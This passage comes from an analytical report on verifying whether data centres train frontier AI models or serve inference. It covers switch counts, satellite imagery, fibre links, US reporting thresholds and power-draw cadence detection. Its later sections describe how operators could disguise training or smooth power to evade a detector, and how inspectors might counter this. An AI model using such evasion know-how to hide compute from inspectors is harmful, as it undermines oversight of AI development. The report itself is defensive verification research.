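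Spare switches create another uncertainty. An operator that kept 5 per cent extra for the large hall would have 256 switches in storage, more than the 96 needed to join 2,048 chips. Some large operators also design their own switches and have contract manufacturers build them. Their purchases appear as chips, circuit boards and optical parts from several suppliers, so there are no sales of finished switches for an observer to count.

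The type of network is becoming less informative too. InfiniBand, which links servers in AI clusters and supercomputers, had 80 per cent of the market for AI backend networks in 2023, according to Dell'Oro figures reported by ITPro. Large InfiniBand orders were therefore a fairly specific sign of an AI cluster. Dell'Oro expects Ethernet, which is standard in ordinary data centres, to overtake it.

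Purchase records are most useful when an observer can match them to chips at the same address. Five backend ports per chip would indicate a full three-tier network, while half a port per chip would strongly suggest only a frontend network. This matching is difficult because outsiders can trace few frontier chips to specific facilities, and switches are harder to trace because they are smaller, cheaper and more widely used.

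### Fleets built for both uses

A rich backend network is weaker evidence of training if operators use the same halls for training and inference, as Microsoft tells its investors it aims to do. In October 2025, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a "fungible fleet" that handles pretraining, later training, synthetic data generation and inference, as well as ordinary work such as databases and streaming. He said that this interchangeability, together with continuous optimisation, gives Microsoft the best return on its investment.

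The shortage of capacity strengthens the case for this approach. According to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said on the same call that the company had been short of infrastructure for many quarters and that demand was rising in many places at once. A company short of capacity loses money whenever a hall sits idle because it suits only one kind of work.

Training and inference hardware is only partly interchangeable. Converge Digest reports that Microsoft planned to use its own Maia 200 chip first for inference and synthetic data generation. By July 2026, it was using the chip to support both OpenAI's models and its own. A hall full of such chips is more likely to be serving users than one full of general-purpose GPUs, so the type of chip is useful evidence alongside the network.

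Interchangeability also matters when a training cluster ages. An operator that buys faster chips for its next training run can use the old ones to serve customers, and has little reason to remove their backend network. Nadella's opening remarks in October 2025 and July 2026 establish Microsoft's intention and commercial motive, but they include no example of such a move and so don't show how often it happens.

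A rich backend network shows only that training is possible, since new halls may have one for inference alone. Calabria defines the backend as a network for both training and inference, and during inference, traffic between a model's experts or transfers of cached context can keep it busy.

### What a missing backend shows

The absence of a rich backend can be more informative than its presence. In an invented example, 20 of 100 halls train large models and 80 serve users, and 19 of the training halls and 40 of the inference halls have a rich backend. A hall with a rich backend then has about a one-in-three chance of being used for training, while a hall without one has a one-in-41 chance. Inspectors should therefore weigh the two findings separately.

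The conclusion depends on how the observer established that a backend network is absent. A missing purchase record is weak evidence when the operator could have bought through a distributor or used equipment from another site. Tracing the cables in the hall gives much stronger evidence. Inspectors should also look inside the racks. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* describes Nvidia's 72-chip racks as having one backend network card per chip. If those cards are in place, the operator needs only switches and cables to build a backend later.

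The frontend also needs checking, because a non-blocking one could carry the gradients for training, at least while few users were competing for it. In the comparison above, 18 servers with 200 Gbit/s each give a rack 3,600 Gbit/s, and the 671-billion-parameter model needs about 2,150 Gbit/s per rack to exchange gradients within a ten-second step. At 4:1 oversubscription, a rack can count on only 900 Gbit/s across the hall. The exchange would then take 24 seconds, so training would take at least 2.4 times as long.

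This calculation assumes that a replica fits in one rack. A model that spread its experts over several racks would also have to send expert traffic across the frontend. In DeepSeek's training run, that traffic could reach 60 Gbit/s per chip in the forward pass alone, while the 4:1 frontend provides 12.5 Gbit/s per chip. A hall without a backend is thus much worse at training the largest models, but an inspector needs a measurement of the frontend's speed before treating "frontend only" as reassuring.

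### Link speed in law

American regulators have tried to define large AI clusters partly by the speed of their links. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the order covered machines in a single data centre that were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" and together capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023). "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected even if their data must pass through others.

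The Commerce Department's proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), raised the speed to over 300 Gbit/s. It kept the computing threshold but specified how to count operations: a multiplication followed by an addition counted as two, and companies could not count the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. It also dropped the single-data-centre condition, so an operator could not avoid reporting just by splitting a cluster between sites joined by fast links. Companies would have reported every quarter, including on clusters they planned to acquire within six months. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the order containing the instruction that the proposed rule was meant to carry out.

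The definitions give different answers for the two halls of 65,536 chips. If each chip performed 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, both halls would pass the computing threshold. A hall with a 400 Gbit/s backend would meet both speed conditions. The frontend-only hall, with 200 Gbit/s ports, would have been reportable under the order but not under the proposed rule. If its ports were upgraded to 400 Gbit/s, both would cover it, even though it would still have no backend.

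Neither text specifies whether the speed applies to a single link, a whole server or each chip. This matters because some networks divide a chip's bandwidth among several parallel links. Eight links of 100 Gbit/s carry as much as one of 800 Gbit/s, but none of them is "over 100 Gbit/s" by itself. The definitions also don't address oversubscription, so a cluster whose fast links all converge on one overloaded switch would qualify, as would a full fat-tree.

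A threshold based on a fixed speed also becomes outdated quickly. Dell'Oro expected most new AI backend ports to run at 800 Gbit/s in 2025 and 1,600 Gbit/s in 2027, according to ITPro. At those speeds, either threshold would cover almost every new backend and many fast frontends. This is a minor problem for a reporting rule, which only has to identify clusters worth asking about. A rule that prohibited training-capable networks would need a measure closer to what training requires, such as the capacity per chip between the two halves of a cluster.

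## What can be seen from outside: buildings, sites and the fibre between them

Counting switch ports requires access to the hall or to a vendor's sales records, but an outsider with neither can still photograph a site from above, read its permits and follow news of its construction. From these sources, they can estimate how much power the site can use fairly well, and how many chips it holds more roughly. The same sources are much weaker evidence of what the chips are doing. In particular, an outsider can't reliably infer that one huge campus is used for training or that scattered sites are used for inference.

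### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's public database of AI data centres covered an estimated 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44 per cent, across 86 sites. By 3 December 2026 the estimate had reached 46 per cent, but with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent, so it is uncertain how much capacity the database misses.

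Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts build an entry. They learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or a search of satellite pictures, and look for three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Then they estimate its power from the cooling. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site's cooling capacity limits how much computing it can do. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and apply a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products:

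IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × equipment overhead)

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The equipment overhead covers everything in the servers and halls besides the AI chips, and Epoch often sets it at 1.74. At that value, a site with 100 MW of IT power and chips that draw 1 kW each would hold about 57,000 chips.

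The first formula can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW. Elsewhere, the model's results fell between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value, and Epoch expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. A large error is more likely when analysts misidentify the equipment. They first mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, though they can house tens of thousands of chips.

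Air-quality permits provide a separate check. American operators normally need one because diesel generators pollute, and it lists the generators and their capacity. Some applications also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak power, but at the largest AI sites it increasingly falls short. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

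### What Epoch assumed at Horinger

Epoch had less paperwork to draw on for its November 2026 study of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of the study, puts the capacity of four densely cooled buildings, three of them in operation, at 286 MW. Epoch compared this figure with the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW).

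Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's database entry, projects only 216 MW of IT power for the same four buildings. The gap matches Epoch's adjustment for empty racks, which multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 per cent, the occupancy rate reported for the surrounding development zone. If Huawei had filled every rack, the campus would hold almost a third more chips and look much the same from above.

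The chip types are also inferred. Epoch estimates from Huawei's chip sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation, that the three working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together they equal about 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

A wrong guess about the chips can matter more than an error in the power estimate. For Alibaba's Zhangbei site, Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* gives the equivalent of 66,000 H100s at 85 MW. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* gives 32,000 at 169 MW and assumes Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to meet American export rules. The first entry implies four times as much computing capacity per megawatt as the second, and the simplest explanation is that the assumed chip changed.

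Images can also show whether a building is operating. Epoch judged Horinger's first building operational in June 2025 partly because moving fan blades had left coloured smears in the image. In March 2026, analysts saw water vapour above that building but none above another, where a crane still stood. At Zhangbei they found snow in some of the fan openings and concluded that those chillers were off, since warm air would have melted it. But training and inference both heat the chips, so these signs can't distinguish between them.

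### What the roof hides

Satellite pictures don't show racks, chips, switches or the cables between them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, they are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site. Pictures taken before the roof goes on may reveal how many rows of racks are planned, but not how much of a backend network, if any, will connect the rows. A single entry in Epoch AI's database can cover several buildings that share an owner or operator and usually stand less than 10 km apart, but Epoch notes that they may not be networked together.

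Photographs are useful for checking claims about things outdoors. In April 2025, the data-centre company Khazna announced that the steel structures at its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but the Federation's analyst found them still unfinished in pictures from that summer. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when xAI had permits for 15. Photographs could not check an operator's claim that a site was only for inference in the same way.

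Analysts who label a site as a training site therefore usually rely on what someone has told them. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* reports that the operator of a campus in Inner Mongolia described it as handling training-related requests. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the Chinese developer Z.ai will train its models at a new site. Such statements can go out of date, because a new tenant can change the workload without changing anything visible in satellite images. The Federation describes Colossus 1 as one of the largest operational training clusters, while Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as its owner and Anthropic as its user.

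### Does a large campus mean training?

A large campus is plausibly a training site, because short cables make it easier for thousands of chips to exchange gradients. Epoch expects companies to prefer single campuses for training as long as they can get enough power, because a distributed run is harder to engineer and has more points of failure.

But companies also put data centres close together for reasons unrelated to training. While looking for a Meta site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch's analysts also found Amazon and Microsoft sites. DeepSeek reportedly plans a site of about 1 GW in Ulanqab, the city with the VNET campus. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* connects the location with a Chinese programme that steers computing towards regions with cheap electricity, which is just as attractive to a company that serves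 chatbots.

A large campus may also handle both training and inference. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites to train and run models, and according to TechInformed, the network between them also supports Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. A training site doesn't have to be enormous, either. At roughly 200 kW per 72-chip rack, the figure Epoch uses in one of its studies, a 100 MW site could power about 36,000 GPUs. That is well above Barnett's lower figure of 10,000 for training a frontier model, yet Epoch says its searches may miss smaller sites, including those below 100 MW.

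### Training runs that span several sites

Companies have already trained large models across more than one site, which undermines the other half of the shortcut. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, has collected public statements about these runs. Google trained the first Gemini models across several sites, with multiple clusters at each. It grouped its own AI chips (TPUs) into superpods of 4,096. Each superpod held one replica of the model, so only gradients had to cross between superpods. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5.

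These cases don't show that long distances are common. Lockwood gives no distances for GPT-4.5, and two clusters can be side by side. For Gemini 2.5, Epoch suspects that Google used two to four buildings near each other. In a test, however, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 km apart, through a dedicated fibre network that it calls the AI WAN (wide-area network). Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. In TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*, the company's Alistair Speirs describes a network of sites working on one job. These statements describe what the network is for, and they come from a company promoting its product. A named model trained across the two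 sites would be stronger evidence.

The capacity looks sufficient, however. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that the network supported up to 400 Tbit/s. The 671-billion-parameter model's gradient is 10.7 Tbit. If each site first combined the gradients of its own replicas, it would need to send the other site only one copy per step. Sending that copy would take about a quarter of a second at a tenth of the stated capacity, while a training step takes ten seconds. Scattered sites are therefore weak evidence of inference when their owner can join them with dedicated fibre.

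### A 10 GW run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out what a much larger distributed run would require. The design places data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare, and connects them with a 4,800 km ring of fibre. Together the sites would power about 51,000 racks of 72 GPUs, or 3.7 million chips. In Epoch's scenario, these chips would pretrain a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days.

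Epoch assumes 1.1 billion tokens per training step, so the run needs about 1.8 million steps, and each may take up to 4.8 seconds. To keep the slowdown below 5 per cent even if none of the gradient exchange overlaps with computing, the sites must complete the exchange in less than about 250 milliseconds.

Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fibre. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 million Gbit. If the sites send data round the ring in both directions at once, each link carries only about one copy of the gradient each way, instead of two copies one way. Links of 6 Pbit/s (6 million Gbit/s) would transfer this in about 190 milliseconds, or roughly 220 including the light's travel time. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

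Such links are cheap compared with the data centres. One pair of fibres can carry 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s, so each link needs about 120 pairs. Epoch estimates that the fibre and its installation would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than half a per cent of the $90 billion cost of building the sites, and the racks would cost another $150 billion.

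This budget is too low because it omits the long-haul transceivers. Each link has 7,500 channels, and each channel has a transceiver at both ends, so the ring needs about 345,000 transceivers. At an illustrative $10,000 each, they would cost $3.5 billion, over eight times Epoch's whole network budget. Epoch also leaves out amplifiers, which it estimates would add at most $4.8 million. With one amplifier per fibre every 80 km, a common spacing, that would allow only about $330 per amplifier. But even if transceivers and amplifiers cost $10,000 each, the network would cost less than 2 per cent as much as the buildings and racks, so Epoch's conclusion about cost still holds.

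The batch size matters more. Epoch extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published research on the critical batch size, but DeepSeek used at most 63 million tokens per batch for V3. With batches that small, the run would need 32 million steps of about 0.27 seconds each, and the 24 milliseconds that light takes to travel round the ring would alone exceed the 5 per cent allowance. More bandwidth would not shorten that delay, although overlapping communication with computing might hide some of it.

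### Following the fibre

Fibre between sites is more direct evidence about joint training than distance is, but it is harder to see. In Epoch's design, builders would bury the cables along major highways. Satellite images might show the trench while it was open. Afterwards, the best public evidence would be permits from highway authorities and local governments, and these records vary widely from place to place. A permit for the route may not show how many fibres an AI company will use or what it will use them for.

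An operator can also avoid new construction by buying or leasing fibre already in the ground. *Infinite scale* refers to over 120,000 new fibre miles in a year, but Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that some of the network's cables were acquired years ago and repurposed. A search of recent permits would miss those cables. The mileage is also hard to interpret because network companies usually count each strand separately in "fibre miles". If Microsoft does so, 120,000 miles could be a single 144-strand cable about 830 miles long. By the same count, Epoch's ring would need over 700,000 miles.

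Orders for long-haul transceivers are more specific evidence than the fibre itself, because the transceivers at each end determine how much data a fibre carries. Vendors could pick these orders out of their records, since long-haul transceivers differ from the short-range modules used inside a hall. An order for 345,000 transceivers would be hard to overlook. But two sites training the 671-billion-parameter model could exchange gradients in about a second over 14 channels of 800 Gbit/s, which would need only 28 transceivers and a quarter of one fibre pair's capacity. An order that small would be hard to distinguish from those of telephone and internet companies, which buy the same equipment for ordinary traffic.

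| Clue | Who can see it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoining buildings | Anyone with satellite pictures | Cheap power attracts both uses |
| Data-centre permits | Local authorities; often the public | They show size and plans, not workload |
| Fibre construction permits | Highway and local authorities; sometimes the public | Existing fibre needs no new trench |
| Fibre sales and leases | The fibre's owner and its customer | Several services may share the fibre |
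| Long-haul optics orders | Vendor and buyer | A two-site run needs very few |

Even a confirmed high-capacity link between data centres may serve purposes other than training, such as moving cached context. The 3.8 Tbit/s of cached context from the 512-GPU MiniMax cluster would be more than a third of the 10.7 Tbit/s that the two training sites would need to exchange gradients within one second.

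Fibre evidence is most useful for detecting the largest distributed training runs. A 23-site ring would require permits in many jurisdictions and a huge optics order, while a link between two sites could look like part of a company's ordinary network. An outsider who can't rule out such a link should count the two sites' chips together when judging what their owner could train.

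## What the power draw shows

Cooling equipment and permits show roughly how much power a site can use, but not how its use changes over time, which depends partly on the work it does. Over hours, a long training run should draw steady power, while inference for live users should rise and fall with demand. Over seconds, chips in a training run raise and lower their power together in a regular rhythm, while the power draw of chips serving users fluctuates irregularly. Hourly readings are easier to obtain, but the fast rhythm is much better evidence of training.

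### Why hourly readings mislead

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a large training run to a steady industrial load, because thousands of accelerators work near their rated power for days or months. Inference follows users' habits, so its load has daily and weekly cycles. An observer with hourly readings might therefore label a flat load as training and a daily cycle as inference.

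Batch inference is an exception to this rule. In a batch job, such as summarising a million documents, no user is waiting, so the operator can run it at any hour. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of servers with four H100s each, sampling ten times a second. A server running Meta's Llama-3 70B language model drew about 2.8 kW both when it answered 25 prompts a second from a live stream and when it worked through a large batch of prompts submitted all at once. A site that ran such batches around the clock would have a load as flat as a training run's.

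Sites that only train can also have a daily cycle. Vercellino and colleagues used their measurements to simulate a year at two sites, one running training and fine-tuning jobs and the other serving live users. They took the job timing from a Chinese AI laboratory's records and the request timing from Microsoft's. The table compares the two sites at four levels of use. Variation is the standard deviation of the load divided by its average, calculated here from their published figures.

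| Servers in use, on average | Variation, training site | Variation, inference site | Peak / average, training site | Peak / average, inference site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 23% | 2.56 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 45% | 28% | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 40% | 28% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 30% | 20% | 1.24 | 1.21 |

The training site's load varied more than the inference site's at every level, the opposite of what the rule predicts. Its load came from thousands of short jobs a day, which people tended to submit in the daytime. At both sites the daily cycle faded at 80 per cent use, because the servers were busy most of the time.

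A single frontier run that occupied a whole site for weeks would fit the rule better, but the simulation did not include one. Mixed sites would still be hard to classify. Suppose serving live users takes 80 MW in the evening but only 40 MW before dawn. If the operator fills the gap with other work, the site draws about 80 MW at all hours, and the hourly readings look the same whether that work is batch inference or training. An interchangeable fleet like the one Microsoft wants would make such mixing easy.

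The end of a training run may be easier to notice than the run itself. According to *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026), a site's load can fall steeply when a training job that has lasted days or weeks finishes and no other work is waiting. But a fault or planned maintenance could cause the same drop, and if the drop did mark the end of a run, the model would already be trained.

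### The rhythm of a training step

The faster pattern comes from the training step. Chips draw high power during the forward and backward passes and less while they exchange gradients. The chips wait for one another, so their power draw rises and falls at nearly the same time. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, put the frequency at about one cycle per second, with the high-power phase lasting 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle.

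Because the chips' power draw rises and falls together during training, their swings add up. Vercellino and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned a model on two to 16 servers, the variation in total power grew in proportion to the number of servers. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, so they grow only with the square root of the number. The combined swing of 1,250 replicas would be 1,250 times that of one replica if they trained in step, but only about 35 times if each served its own users.

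Estimates of the swing's size differ widely. In Ko and Zhu's model, power falls by about 30 per cent in the low phase, while *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on protecting the grid from these swings, says large clusters may lose 80 to 95 per cent of their load in fractions of a second. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) reports changes as fast as 193.7 MW per second in a power trace derived from a training job on H100s, far faster than conventional generators can follow.

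The power draw is also less regular than a simple alternation between two levels. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) points out that chips draw more than idle power while communicating and that the length of each step varies slightly. The division of each step between computing and communicating also depends on the model. Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, spend well over half of each step computing, whereas some mixture-of-experts models spend more than half communicating.

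Inference power also fluctuates quickly. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), which models inference power from measured traces, describes GPUs that shift rapidly between prompt processing, lower-power token generation and idling. But requests arrive at irregular times, and serving software changes the mix of requests at every step, so Kimpson and colleagues expect these fluctuations to spread over many frequencies instead of concentrating at one.

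### How to follow a drifting cadence

A perfectly steady rhythm would be easy to find by calculating the power spectrum, which shows how strongly the power draw varies at each frequency, and looking for a narrow peak. A training run that completes 0.9 steps per second would produce a peak at 0.9 hertz (Hz, cycles per second).

Real runs speed up and slow down, though. An overheating chip or a congested link can cut a run's speed by tens of per cent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Over a few minutes the peak wanders and smears out. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by borrowing a method that engineers developed for sonar and astronomers later used to search for gravitational waves. It has six steps:

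1. Record the site's power 20 times a second for five minutes and subtract the average. Cut the 6,000 readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, each starting eight seconds after the last.
2. Calculate the spectrum of each frame between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, which gives 23 frequency bins.
3. Divide the strength of each bin by the median strength in its frame, and take the natural logarithm. The result is the bin's contrast. A bin of median strength has a contrast of 0, and one 20 times as strong has a contrast of 3.
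4. Consider paths that pick one bin in each frame, and give every path a score:

   score = (sum of contrasts along the path − total number of bins moved) / number of frames

5. Find the path with the highest score.
6. Flag the five minutes as training if that score exceeds a threshold.

The method works because it penalizes a path for moving between bins. If a training run slows down and its peak shifts by one bin, the path loses one point by following the peak but then gains about three points in every later frame, so it stays on the peak. In the irregular fluctuations of inference, the strongest bin changes from frame to frame, so a path loses points at every jump if it follows the strongest bin and passes through mostly ordinary bins if it doesn't.

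There are about 10<sup>49</sup> possible paths, too many to score one by one. At each frame, the Viterbi algorithm keeps only the best path to each bin, so it compares at most 23 candidates per bin. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91, the score that 1 per cent of simulated inference sites exceed. Their example inference trace scored 0.73.

The evaluation used 400 simulated five-minute traces, 200 with a large training run and 200 with inference in its place. The tracker detected every training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, measured as a standard deviation, and 96 per cent at 1.5 Hz. A simpler test that looked for a fixed peak detected 98 per cent of steady runs, but only 23 per cent at a drift of 0.4 Hz. A near-optimal test detected every run, but it was given the average spectra of both kinds of site in advance, which the tracker does not need.

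The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is uncertain because only two of the 200 inference traces exceeded the threshold. Even if real sites behaved exactly like the simulated ones, that count would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

An inspector would watch for much longer than five minutes, so Kimpson and colleagues also combine the results of many windows. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows without the large training run. They then find the fraction p of simulated windows that score at least as high, multiply a running total by 1/(2√p), and flag the site when the total reaches 1,000. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 multiplies the total by about 35, so two such windows are enough to flag a site after ten minutes. A window with a p of one half multiplies the total by about 0.7.

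At a site without a large training run, these multipliers average one, and the total has at most a one in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000, however long the inspector watches. In 2,000 simulated days at such sites, the test raised three false alarms. The one in 1,000 limit assumes that the windows are independent, which may not be true at a real site where the same background jobs run for weeks.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who know the detector and alter their training to avoid it. They tested eight strategies in a total of 46 settings, and in 43 of these the tracker detected at least 95 per cent of five-minute windows. The most effective disguise they found hid 73 per cent of the windows, but the combined test flagged 87 per cent of those runs within a day. Watching for longer would have caught few of the rest. The disguise also raised the computation needed to reach the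 same result by 81 to 93 per cent, depending on how well the operator tuned the run. They measured this increase on a very small model, with 30 million parameters, and it may be different for a frontier model.

### Why a utility's records are too slow

The meter can be simple. According to Kimpson and colleagues, it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An inspector could clamp one onto an existing cable and protect it against tampering.

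The meter must take two readings a second because of how fast the rhythm is. A meter needs more than two readings per cycle, or the cycle will look slower than it is. At two readings a second, rhythms faster than 1 Hz appear at false, lower frequencies, but the tracker can still follow them there. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Many digital instruments filter out frequencies too fast for them to record correctly. A meter that does this needs about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

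Averaging weakens the signal in a different way. If each reading is the mean over τ seconds, a rhythm of f cycles per second shrinks to this fraction of its true size:

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

For a 1 Hz rhythm, half-second averages preserve 64 per cent of the swing. One-second averages remove it, because each reading covers one whole cycle and the high and low phases cancel. In the simulations, detection fell from 94 per cent with half-second averages to 32 per cent with one-second averages.

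If an electricity company records only the average over each 15 minutes (900 seconds), at most 1/2,800 of a 1 Hz rhythm remains, by the formula. A 30 MW swing in a training run's power would leave a ripple of at most about 11 kW, far smaller than ordinary changes in a large site's cooling load. The analyst could not recover the rhythm even from a perfect meter, because there is only one reading for every 900 cycles. Such records can show only the daily patterns, which are ambiguous.

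Grid operators have faster data, which may help when a training run spans several sites. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, use the one-second readings that operators already collect at substations. They remove slow trends from each substation's readings and measure how strongly the remainders move together over 30 seconds. If every pair among N substations has the same correlation ρ, their index is:

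index = (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N

With three substations, the index is 0.33 when their loads are unrelated and 0.8 when their correlation is 0.7. Readings taken once a second are too infrequent to capture a 1 Hz rhythm, so the method looks for changes shared across substations that last about 10 to 30 seconds.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested it only on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. They wanted to warn grid operators when the power draw of several data centres suddenly swings together, and the cause matters little for that purpose. An inspector, however, would have to rule out other causes. For example, Mughees and colleagues report that a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia in July 2024 made many data centres switch to backup power, which removed about 1,500 MW of load across 25 to 30 substations.

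### How far the simulations can be trusted

Nobody has yet tested the tracker on a real data centre. Its training model has some support because Ko and Zhu took its values from published measurements and found that its output looked like public power traces. They could not check it more precisely, as companies keep power data for whole facilities private. Kimpson and colleagues plan a test with several GPUs and an external meter.

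The inference model has weaker support. Kimpson and colleagues built it from descriptions of how serving software schedules requests, chose the sizes of the fluctuations themselves, and did not compare the result with measured traces. They cautiously gave the whole site the fluctuations of a single replica, although the fluctuations of many independent replicas would partly cancel and make the load smoother. But they also assumed that inference has no regular rhythm.

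Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that some real inference may also have a repeating power pattern. Servers that only process prompts repeat similar forward passes and transfers when demand is constant, as do servers running a large batch job. Prompt-processing servers could become a common source of false alarms as more operators separate prompt processing from generation. The researchers also tested five artificial loads that did not train a model, including an inference service whose requests arrived in regular waves and a power controller that switched up and down. Three classifiers more elaborate than the tracker each labelled at least 97 per cent of these traces as training. A better classifier would not solve the problem, because no power meter can distinguish between two activities that draw power in the same way.

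Hardware can also produce a rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues measured one at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, and it came from the card's power management. It should matter less in a large cluster, because the cards' controllers are not synchronised. Compared with one card, 10,000 cards would produce a combined effect about 100 times as large, while the swing from a training run would be 10,000 times as large. Inspectors could also list each site's known rhythms in advance and discount them, though they would need access to the equipment.

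The search is also limited to steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, while DeepSeek's V3 run had 20-second steps, which correspond to 0.05 Hz. An inspector can search for slower rhythms by using longer frames. To capture as many cycles of a 20-second step as of a one-second step, an inspector would need frames of more than five minutes and an observation of about 100 minutes. That is still short compared with a frontier run, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test it, and slow changes in users' demand or cooling might interfere more at those frequencies.

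Even a correct detection does not reveal how large a training run is. If an agreement allows fine-tuning or small training runs, their rhythms can also set off the tracker. Total energy use does not reveal a run's size either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) find in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that total energy use puts only a weak limit on how much computing a site could have done.

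### Smoothing that protects the grid

Operators have reasons unrelated to inspection for flattening their power draw. Fast, repeated swings can damage generators and destabilise the grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites proposals that would limit the size and frequency of a site's swings as a condition of its grid connection. If such rules spread, the sites with the clearest training rhythm would have to suppress it.

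Both equipment and software can smooth these swings in power draw. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage, recommends supercapacitors for swings shorter than a second because they tolerate constant charging and discharging better than batteries do. Batteries for a whole site hold more energy, but *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes controlling them well enough as an open problem. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that steadies the total load by giving GPUs extra work during the low-power phases of pretraining.

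Partial smoothing would not defeat the tracker. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment that removed half of the swing near the cadence, detection fell by at most two percentage points. It fell to between 45 and 63 per cent when the equipment removed 90 per cent or more of the swing at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz. They did not simulate an energy store large enough to flatten the load completely, but they accept that it would erase the signal at a meter on the grid side.

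They propose placing the meter, or a second one, between the energy store and the accelerators, where the load still swings. A meter on the store would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge at the training cadence to cancel the swings. Either meter can stay well away from the chips if the store serves the whole site or a row of racks.

Placing a meter to get around smoothing is harder when the smoothing equipment is inside the racks, as *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* proposes. The inspector would then need meters inside individual racks, and a hall with 65,536 chips might have about 910 racks. Software smoothing is harder still to get around this way, because it changes the power the chips themselves draw. Inspectors should therefore ask what smoothing a site uses before choosing where to install a meter, and should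 not treat a flat load as proof of inference or a sign of concealment.

### A probe on a single chip

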